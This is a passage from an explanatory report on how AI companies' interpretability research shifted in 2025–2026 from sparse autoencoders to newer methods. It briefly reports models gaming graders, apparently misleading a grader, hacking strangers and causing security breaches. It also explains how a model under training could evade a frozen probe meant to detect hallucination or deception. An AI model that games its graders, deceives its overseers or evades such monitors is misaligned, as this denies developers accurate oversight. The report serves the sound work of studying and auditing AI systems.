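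Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the reason in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even those with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as the chocolate, but none for the idea that all the habits exploited known flaws.

Earlier experiments at Anthropic had supported the same conclusion. Agents did well with an SAE trained on the documents about the flaws, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an SAE may mostly work as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. This weakens the best evidence that SAEs can find unexpected things, because the SAE in the original game had been trained on those documents.

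The comparison was not quite even, however, because an NLA starts as a copy of the model under investigation and inherits whatever that model learned from the documents, while an SAE starts with no such knowledge. This is a fair advantage, since Anthropic always has its own models to copy, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from using sentences instead of latents. The team had also changed an earlier study's grading rules, which it thought were too strict, to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. It checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of the authors had graded by hand.

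NLAs also had clear limits. When the agent could search the text from the first stage of training, searching was enough, and the NLA was almost a distraction. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring flaws. Even the successful version failed in at least 85% of attempts.

### Where the descriptions go wrong

The most serious weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain invented claims. For a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But the team could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which can be checked against it. Descriptions of the model's private reasoning matter most to an auditor, and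 they can't be checked this way.

The researchers can test some of these claims by editing a description. They changed the references to the rabbit rhyme to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then replaced "rabbit" about half the time, usually with "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured part of the model's plan, although some of the new endings were odd.

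The descriptions also become less well written as training goes on, and producing them takes a lot of compute. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, which Anthropic says makes it impractical for long transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training.

### The Jacobian lens

The second new method, the Jacobian lens, was published in July 2026 and takes much less compute to run. It picks out the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize", a phrase quoted in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026). A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here record how much each of the model's outputs would change if one number in the activations changed slightly. Researchers average these tables over many tokens to get a single matrix for each layer. Multiplying a new activation vector by that matrix gives a list of words that the activation tends to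 make the model say, whether or not the model says them this time.

The title of Anthropic's announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), refers to a theory of the human mind in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate thought while the rest runs automatically. The paper argues that language models have something functionally similar. The first version of the lens was noisy because some tokens contributed unreliable derivatives. In October, Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings.

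An SAE is meant to account for everything in a model's activations, but the lens covers only what the model could readily put into words, which may leave out most of what goes on inside it. A team that still wanted a complete list of the model's concepts would not have chosen the lens, so the choice is evidence that the team's goal changed as well as its method.

The lens is also another sign that the companies' researchers follow one another closely. Anthropic's improved version incorporates the R-lens, the 2026 project that Nanda worked on. Anthropic also asked outside researchers, including Nanda, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, for commentaries on the original paper. The commentaries included a replication of some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model.

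### The statement of December 2026

Lindsey writes that for most of its history, Anthropic's team mainly tried to understand neural networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also wants to study model cognition at several levels of abstraction, which still leaves room for basic research on how models think and how they generalise (how training on some examples changes behaviour in other situations).

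Lindsey first attributes the change to the needs of present-day safety work. Anthropic wants to understand misbehaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and predict how training will affect a model's later conduct. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at reasoning without writing the steps down. Investigators of real incidents also need interpretability because they often have to work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

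None of these reasons is a test result about SAEs. This part of the statement does not mention that SAEs had lost to linear probes or that they had failed to help in Anthropic's own auditing experiments. In Google DeepMind's March 2025 announcement, by contrast, such comparisons were the main argument. The omission does not prove that the results played no part at Anthropic, since an update on priorities is mostly about what a team will do next.

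A Chinese commentary, Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), also offers a scientific reason for the change, which is researchers' growing realisation that completely reverse-engineering a large network might be impossible in the near term. But it does not quote anyone at Anthropic saying this, so it may be the commentator's own interpretation. The article also reports that Anthropic does not yet consider its methods for monitoring activations reliable enough to be the main line of defence, though they can catch problems that other methods miss.

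Lindsey's reasons fit the common-shock explanation best, because they concern changes in AI models and not the quality of any interpretability method. A common shock would also explain why Anthropic kept using SAEs where they helped, which is harder to understand if it had lost faith in them. The dates fit less well, because the shift took place over the year before December 2026 and Mythos 5.2 came out only in November. That release could have confirmed a worry the team already had, but it cannot have started the shift. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a more likely early cause, because it showed in 2025 that a model's visible good behaviour could be misleading.

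The new time horizon of 6 to 18 months, counted from December 2026, runs from June 2027 to June 2028, which is also close to Amodei's goal of having interpretability detect most problems by 2027. With that date approaching, the team would have had reason to favour quick results even if nothing unexpected had happened in 2026. It is unclear from Lindsey's stated reasons or the published test results how much the goal mattered.

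### The company's interests

In his essay, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, to gain "a unique advantage" in industries where customers need reasons for a decision. Mortgage lenders, for example, may be legally unable to use a model whose decisions they can't explain. Such customers would want each decision explained, which attribution graphs come closer to doing than steering vectors or audits. The team's published work moved away from attribution graphs and toward those other methods, so there is little sign that Anthropic redirected the team to develop this product.

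The need to release new models fits the incentive explanation better. Interpretability now contributes to the audits Anthropic carries out before each launch, and a good audit reassures customers and regulators. But if commercial pressure prompted the team's new direction, it has not stopped the company from publishing the unflattering case in which Mythos Preview seemed to be misleading its grader. Anthropic also gave away the code for NLAs, along with trained NLAs for several open models, all of which its competitors can use.

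Anthropic has a more sensitive stake in which causes the team finds when it investigates incidents, because the company also builds the model and explains its misconduct to lawmakers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays several criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking strangers were best seen as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, and Amodei has agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Nothing suggests that anyone interfered with the interpretability team's findings.

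Anthropic's share-offering prospectus does little to settle the question, because its stated public purpose and warnings of catastrophic risk are compatible with a large or small interpretability programme, and with long-term or short-term research.

In a reply to Calvin from around the same time, Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological misuse, a delay to Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the list also included the company's extensive reports and system cards, where much of the interpretability team's recent work appears. Amodei therefore presents that work as a sacrifice for safety, though a sceptic could call it part of the cost of selling a model.

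Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. Anyone who accepts this has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to want models released on time and therefore to prefer interpretability tools that work within a release schedule.

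## OpenAI's choice to train sparse models

In November 2025, OpenAI's interpretability team published a method for understanding a network completely, a goal that Google DeepMind gave up a few weeks later. The team trained small new models with so few internal connections that people could trace what the models computed, rather than using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to decompose an existing model. Leo Gao was first author on both this work and OpenAI's 2024 paper on SAEs.

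Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that earlier methods make circuits readable by hiding computations that researchers only partly understand. The resulting circuit may therefore reflect the tool as well as the model. Circuits built from SAE latents had also needed thousands of latents and hundreds of thousands of connections. In March 2025, Google DeepMind had instead objected that SAEs performed worse than linear probes.

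### Training and pruning

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of a network acts on another. In an ordinary, or dense, model almost no weights are zero. Gao and colleagues trained models similar to OpenAI's old GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, slowly lowering the share they kept. In the sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

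Sparse weights limit the connections in a model, whereas an SAE limits how many latents are active at once. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train new models is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

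The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) that could perform it. They gave every component a switch and trained the switches to turn off as many components as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A component that is off is fixed at its average value on the training text.

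A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen. It is necessary if freezing only the circuit ruins the model's performance. The sparse models' circuits passed both tests, and they were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit that selects the closing mark has 12 components and 9 connections.

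Two neurons near the start of the network respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones) uses the first neuron's signal to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the last token. The model uses the copied signal to predict the matching closing mark.

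The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that someone could trace the circuit without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about the two other circuits they studied by hand, where the main parts have 283 and 100 connections. Unlike SAEs, the method for now mostly requires researchers to name a behaviour in advance.

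One of those two circuits decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the text so far. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1. In 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. The sparse model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers had not analyzed the dense models' circuits, so this correct prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

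### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way, and they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, gives the same limit but relies on their paper for it.

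In the forum post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao says the team mainly hopes to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems work.

The researchers also tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. They note in a footnote that each bridge can be viewed as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. OpenAI's alternative to SAEs may therefore need something much like an SAE to explain a model that people use.

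### Outside tests in 2026

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, repeated the main experiment on simple English sentences. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to predict "when" after a phrase with a female name, such as "when rita went to the woods,", and "is" after one with a male name. About 30 components were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting "she" or "he". Predicting English text doesn't require this rule, so pruning had probably assembled the circuit from unrelated parts.

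Drori then pruned a model 100 times on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had different genders. A circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many had found only the second rule, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must have been doing something else. Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori had also set components to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Even so, a circuit can be small, readable and sufficient for a task without being the one the model uses.

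Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each weight matters, without using any tasks. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. To score a rule, they measured how much of the lost performance came back when they restored the weight only where the rule applied (recovery), and again when they restored it only where the rule did not apply (inverse).

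score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. One weight's rule, that the token is "import" or "from", had a perfect score, with recovery of 100% and inverse of 0%.

| Model | Same text as the rule | New text | Strict test on ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
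| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the sampled nonzero weights. Sparse training clearly helps, and the advantage grows as the test gets stricter. But 85% of the weights in the best model still fail the strict test, and a rule that states when a weight matters does not explain what the weight contributes. The rules could describe only simple patterns of tokens, so some of the failures may be due to the limits of the rules rather than the weights themselves. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models did not change.

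### Gao's defence of full understanding

In December 2025 Gao responded to the turn towards pragmatic interpretability with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, noting in a comment that the post was a personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's team. Gao compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can confuse and mislead the programmer. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that full understanding would be more likely to carry over to future AI systems, because people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

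Google DeepMind's team had complained that it could not tell whether its SAE research was making progress. Gao thinks ambitious interpretability work can be measured well by testing whether explanations can replace a model's real activations and whether circuits are necessary and sufficient. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao's team could devise, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and work up. Two months later, Drori's results showed how much the choice of a weaker test matters.

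A commenter replied that full understanding was unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty, the commenter argued, would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter then asked why the work should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain.

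Gao had already conceded in the post that complete understanding might be impossible, and argued that research should make big bets with big payoffs. Another commenter defended seeking deeper understanding even if it is never complete. The commenter argued that pragmatic methods find a warning sign and then select against it, which encourages models to hide the sign, whereas people who understood the cause could correct the cause itself. This is a good reason to want deeper understanding, but it does not show that anyone can achieve it. The same commenter thought a research programme was promising if it might produce results after ten years of effort. Google DeepMind's team gave extra weight to the next two to five years, so the two sides could agree on every finding about SAEs and still choose different work.

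### SAEs as a debugging tool

OpenAI's researchers went on using SAEs while they developed sparse models, mainly to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or false health advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025 they used an SAE on GPT-4o's activations to find the latents whose activity changed most after the bad training, then steered the model with each one to see whether its behaviour changed. They found a latent for a "misaligned persona". OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes latents that became less active after the training, several of which represented a helpful assistant.

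The latents that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimated each latent's effect on particular answers. Testing all 2 million latents one by one would have cost too much, so they used a linear approximation:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

*d* is the latent's direction, *a* is the model's activations, and *ā* is their average over many prompts. The gradient *g* measures how the loss on an answer responds to small changes in the activations. If *g · d* is −0.2 and the activations are 3 units above average along *d*, then δ is 0.6. Moving them back to the average would raise the loss by about 0.6, making the answer less likely, so the latent probably helped produce it.

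They subtracted each latent's score on normal answers from its score on bad answers to the same prompts. They did this for 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on false health information, and for 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering with it made answers provocative and aggressive, and increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

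The two researchers compared their method with the older way of choosing latents and with random latents. They did not compare it with a steering vector taken directly from the two sets of answers, a type of baseline that had outperformed SAEs elsewhere. Still, a shared cause for two such different faults is the sort of unexpected connection SAEs were supposed to reveal. Tom Dupré la Tour had co-written the 2024 SAE paper and Dan Mossing co-wrote the sparse-model paper, so the two were close to OpenAI's other interpretability work and knew the recent news about SAEs.

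### The team in 2026

There is little public evidence about the team in 2026. In February the sparse Python model appeared on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internals of models. A job advertisement from March, OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), shows that the team still wanted to work on "engineering models to have more understandable representations". Mossing, who leads the team, emphasises practical work more than Gao does. The profile *Dan Mossing*, on the website of the MATS mentoring programme, gives Mossing's main interest as "simple, practical interpretability approaches" that make models safer.

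OpenAI's wider safety priorities moved towards immediate problems that summer. In August, according to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman said that the company had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems after unreleased models showed signs of misalignment. He did not mention interpretability in that remark. OpenAI also sought outside help. It held talks with Goodfire and included it among four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November.

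### Would a chatbot company make this bet?

No product can run on OpenAI's sparse models, and the company gave away their weights and the code for viewing their circuits. In its announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI calls sparse training "a very ambitious bet" and describes reading a model's chain of thought as immediately useful and mechanistic interpretability as less so. The incentive explanation would instead have predicted that a company selling a mass-market chatbot would favor inexpensive monitors and quick fixes for faults that users notice, with little patience for anything else.

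A defender of the incentive explanation could reply that the project cost OpenAI little. The paper has six authors, and a model that is 1,000 times too expensive for its ability may still cost little if it is tiny. The work could also attract recruits and improve OpenAI's reputation, and the study of undesirable validation dealt with a fault that matters to a chatbot's users. These points explain why OpenAI could afford sparse models, but not why its researchers chose them over better SAEs or more linear probes. The incentive explanation would have fit a decision to close the project just as well, so the decision to fund it is weak evidence for that explanation.

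The shared-evidence explanation fits OpenAI's choice somewhat better. Researchers who knew SAEs well kept the aim of full understanding, chose a method meant to avoid a defect they saw in SAEs, and continued to use SAEs for debugging. But it is unclear from the paper's date whether they began before or after the negative results of early 2025, and their stated objection to SAEs does not depend on those results.

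Imitation explains Gao's choice poorly. Gao thanked Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic for comments on the December post, so researchers at the three companies were in contact, yet their teams took different directions. The shared shock of rapid AI progress also explains the choice poorly, since OpenAI's researchers saw that progress at least as early as anyone else. It may explain more about 2026, when misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models gave the company an urgent reason to spend on monitoring.

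## Goodfire and the sale of interpretability

Goodfire sells interpretability, so its choice of method affects its income more directly than the same choice would at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The startup first sold access to the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but by February 2026 it was raising money on the basis of other methods. In October 2026 one of its researchers argued that most neurons in language models can be interpreted directly, without an SAE.

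### From Ember to a model design environment

A month after Goodfire began selling access to SAE latents through Ember, its first product, Wu and colleagues found that prompts steered models far better than the latents did. Writing a prompt also costs a developer almost nothing.

Goodfire still attracted investors after the finding, and on 17 April 2025 it announced a $50 million round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The company called Ember its flagship platform and listed SAEs among its researchers' achievements. In July its chief executive, Eric Ho, defended SAEs and transcoders in Goodfire's essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He argued that methods tend to win in machine learning when they improve with more computing power and let a model reveal its own structure, and that SAEs and transcoders already did both. Google DeepMind's team had cut back its SAE research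 four months earlier, but Ho did not discuss the comparisons in which other methods had outperformed SAEs.

Goodfire's next funding round, announced in February 2026, raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion. The announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, mentions neither Ember nor SAEs. Goodfire's main product is now a "model design environment", a platform for studying a model and its training data, changing the model's behaviour and monitoring it in use. Ember was an interface for developers in general, but Goodfire says it now works closely with a few selected customers and wants some of them to commission custom models.

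In an interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, Goodfire's staff acknowledged one reason to look beyond SAEs when they discussed why classifiers built on SAE latents sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations. The tasks included detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), harmful intent and personal information. The last is surprising because Goodfire's own study for Rakuten had reported good results from SAE-based classifiers on personal information, though a classifier can work well and still do worse than a simpler one.

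Ai2, a research institute, publishes its models along with their training data. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used both to study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual examples, and tested fixes that kept the general gains in ability. The company could not easily offer this service for a model whose training data it had never seen, which may help explain why it now prefers close partnerships.

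### Discovery for scientific customers

Goodfire's other line of business is extracting knowledge from scientific models. Its customers and partners include the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation whose Evo 2 model was trained on DNA sequences. Goodfire reports that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from Evo 2's activations. With the company Prima Mente, it studied a model of epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work. Goodfire says this led to a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

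The idea goes back to a project that Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, worked on before founding the company. The researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

Scientific customers want to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which is close to what SAEs originally promised. Ho also points out that researchers can check a scientific model against the physical world. Biologists already know roughly how species are related, so they can tell whether an interpretability method has found the right structure. Nobody has an equivalent reference for checking a chatbot's concepts. A seller of interpretability therefore had a commercial reason to keep using SAEs in biology even if it gave them up for detecting harmful requests.

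### Training on interpretability signals

In February 2026 Goodfire reported that it had halved hallucinations in a language model by using interpretability to guide reinforcement learning. An episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution describes the method as using frozen probes, which are classifiers that stay fixed while the model trains. The probes estimate from the model's activations whether it is making something up, and training favours answers they score as unlikely to be made up, so nobody has to check every answer by hand.

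The usual objection is that a model can lower its score on such a probe in two ways. Suppose a probe multiplies two activations by the weights (1, 0) and adds the results. If the activations are (3, 2) when the model invents a fact, the score is 3. Training might teach the model to stop inventing facts, or to represent the same invention as (0, 4), which scores 0. In the second case, the false statements would continue and the developers would lose a working detector. This matters more for deception than for hallucinations, because a safety team may have few other ways to catch a model that deceives people deliberately.

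Goodfire replies that developers should avoid "fighting backpropagation", the procedure that calculates how each weight should change to improve the training score. If developers only block one unwanted change, training still rewards the same result and may reach it another way. Goodfire would rather change what training rewards, so that the behaviour developers want is also the easiest to learn. According to the podcast's summary, the model in Goodfire's experiment hallucinated less and did not learn to evade the probe.

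Freezing the probe does not guarantee this, since the model in the example above evaded a probe that never changed. It is safer to have the probe read a frozen copy of the model as that copy processes the new model's answers. The new model can then influence the probe only through the text it writes, not through its activations. It could still learn to write vague answers that the probe passes, so the important measurement is a count of false statements that doesn't rely on the probe. Even a clean result on hallucinations would leave some doubt about deception, because deception involves concealment.

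The detector was a probe, so Goodfire's best-known training result relies on the kind of method that had outperformed SAEs in the tests of early 2025.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

Meanwhile, Goodfire was looking for a better way to decompose a whole network. In June 2025 it published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, some of whom had come from Apollo Research. Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights, rather than splitting the activations they produce as an SAE does.

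The method rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs as few of them as possible for any one input. A helper network predicts which pieces matter for an input. The method then removes random amounts of all the others and checks that the model's output stays the same.

For example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

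The semicolons separate the rows. If the input is (1, 1), the layer's output is (4, 4). The first piece produces all of it and the second gives (0, 0), so the second is unnecessary for this input. If the input is (1, −1), the output is (2, −2), and all of it comes from the second piece. The layer therefore responds separately to what its inputs have in common and to how they differ, which is hard to see in the original table because it looks like one mixed operation.

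The best split depends on the data. If the inputs were always (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input would need both of these pieces, so splitting the table by columns would be simpler. As with an SAE, the result partly reflects the texts that the researchers choose.

Because the pieces are parts of the model's own weights, the method is meant to avoid the reconstruction error of SAEs and the doubt about whether SAE latents belong to the model. The shared-evidence explanation predicts this kind of replacement. However, in July 2025 Ho presented the method as an addition to SAEs and wrote that it was still in its very early days.

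### Cammarata's case against superposition

Nick Cammarata takes a more radical position in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. If the neurons never mixed features together, there was little reason to train SAEs to separate them.

The reversal partly concerns Cammarata's own work. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. A car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit. Cammarata also says that the famous neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor*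 (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

The essay's best evidence comes from retraining that network. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata applied later improvements in network design, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% were. A shortage of neurons therefore can't have been the main reason the original ones were hard to interpret.

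Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broad categories, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that the smallest networks pack the most unrelated concepts into each neuron. However, these results concern an image model, and what counts as "easily interpretable" depends on the judgement of someone who already believes the theory.

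Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models grow by "recursive generalization", adding related meanings during training that build on the ones they already have. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is either of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron in such a model can respond strongly. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

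The two estimates used different models, tools and definitions, so comparing them does not show how much more readable networks have become. Cammarata says the new figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job for a neuron. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Most people would accept that link, but a determined investigator can find a link between almost any two things. The theory therefore needs a test that an arbitrary mixture of concepts would fail.

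### The tests on Qwen3.6

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provided more systematic tests on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Each neuron takes two readings of its input, a gate *g* and a value *u*, and combines them as

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

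If *g* is 2, the activation is about 5.3 when *u* is 3 and about −5.3 when *u* is −3. A neuron therefore has two poles, and researchers may need to describe each separately.

The team first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. This raised its loss in predicting text by 2.9%, which suggests that the model relies mostly on strong activations for this task. But the increase is not negligible, and an average over ordinary text can hide damage to a particular skill. The team also reports restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which both readings are negative. SiLU usually keeps these small, so some weak activations probably matter for reasoning.

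To find out what each neuron does within the network, the team next traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons have unrelated functions, but says these functions are few enough to list.

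AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace the neuron with values predicted from its description | 73% of the restorable damage recovered |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

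The first test is fairly easy. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado will rarely confuse a passage about Denver with a random one, but might have more trouble telling it from a passage about Utah. A comparison with random text also would not have revealed that Kantamneni and colleagues' living-room latent failed on French sentences.

The replacement test is harder because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10, and 0.08 of that could in principle be restored, a typical description would recover about 0.06. This result applies to strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

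Tigges and colleagues also included baselines made from random directions. A random direction mixes many neurons in arbitrary proportions, so it should have no single function. If agents could describe random directions about as well as neurons, the clarity of the descriptions would come from the agents and the scoring rather than the network. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs had shown how easily this can happen. Tigges and colleagues' headline figures, 95% and 73%, are not margins over the random directions, so they do not by themselves show that neurons are easier to describe. The figures also do not compare neurons with SAE latents described by the same agents, the comparison a researcher choosing between the two would most want.

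### How other researchers reacted

Cammarata's essay drew extravagant praise online, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. *Media Monitor* reports that several established researchers were much less impressed. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts was not defending SAEs, since he had co-written Wu and colleagues' comparison, in which they did badly.

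Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because describing when a neuron responds does not explain how millions of neurons together produce an answer, and it leaves out attention heads. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and has said that some people took the claims too far.

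Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He and the others were responding to the essay and its preliminary audits, about three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their tests.

### Anthropic's stake and OpenAI's offer

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's April 2025 round, which was its first direct investment in another company, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. In Goodfire's announcement, Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Anthropic was not among the investors Goodfire named in February 2026, but that list was incomplete. Despite the investment, Goodfire has criticised the reasoning behind *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's founding paper on SAEs.

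OpenAI became interested in Goodfire after its own AI systems caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff investigated the breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. They discussed a price more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because Goodfire thought it could be more valuable in another way.

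The companies settled on a smaller arrangement, which OpenAI confirmed on its website on 16 November. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its platform to examine OpenAI's models. Its main task is to monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI calls the arrangement an independent assessment, while Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

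Apollo Research, another of the four groups, will test specific claims, such as whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Goodfire's role, by contrast, is closer to that of a supplier helping a customer improve a product.

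### Two commercial readings

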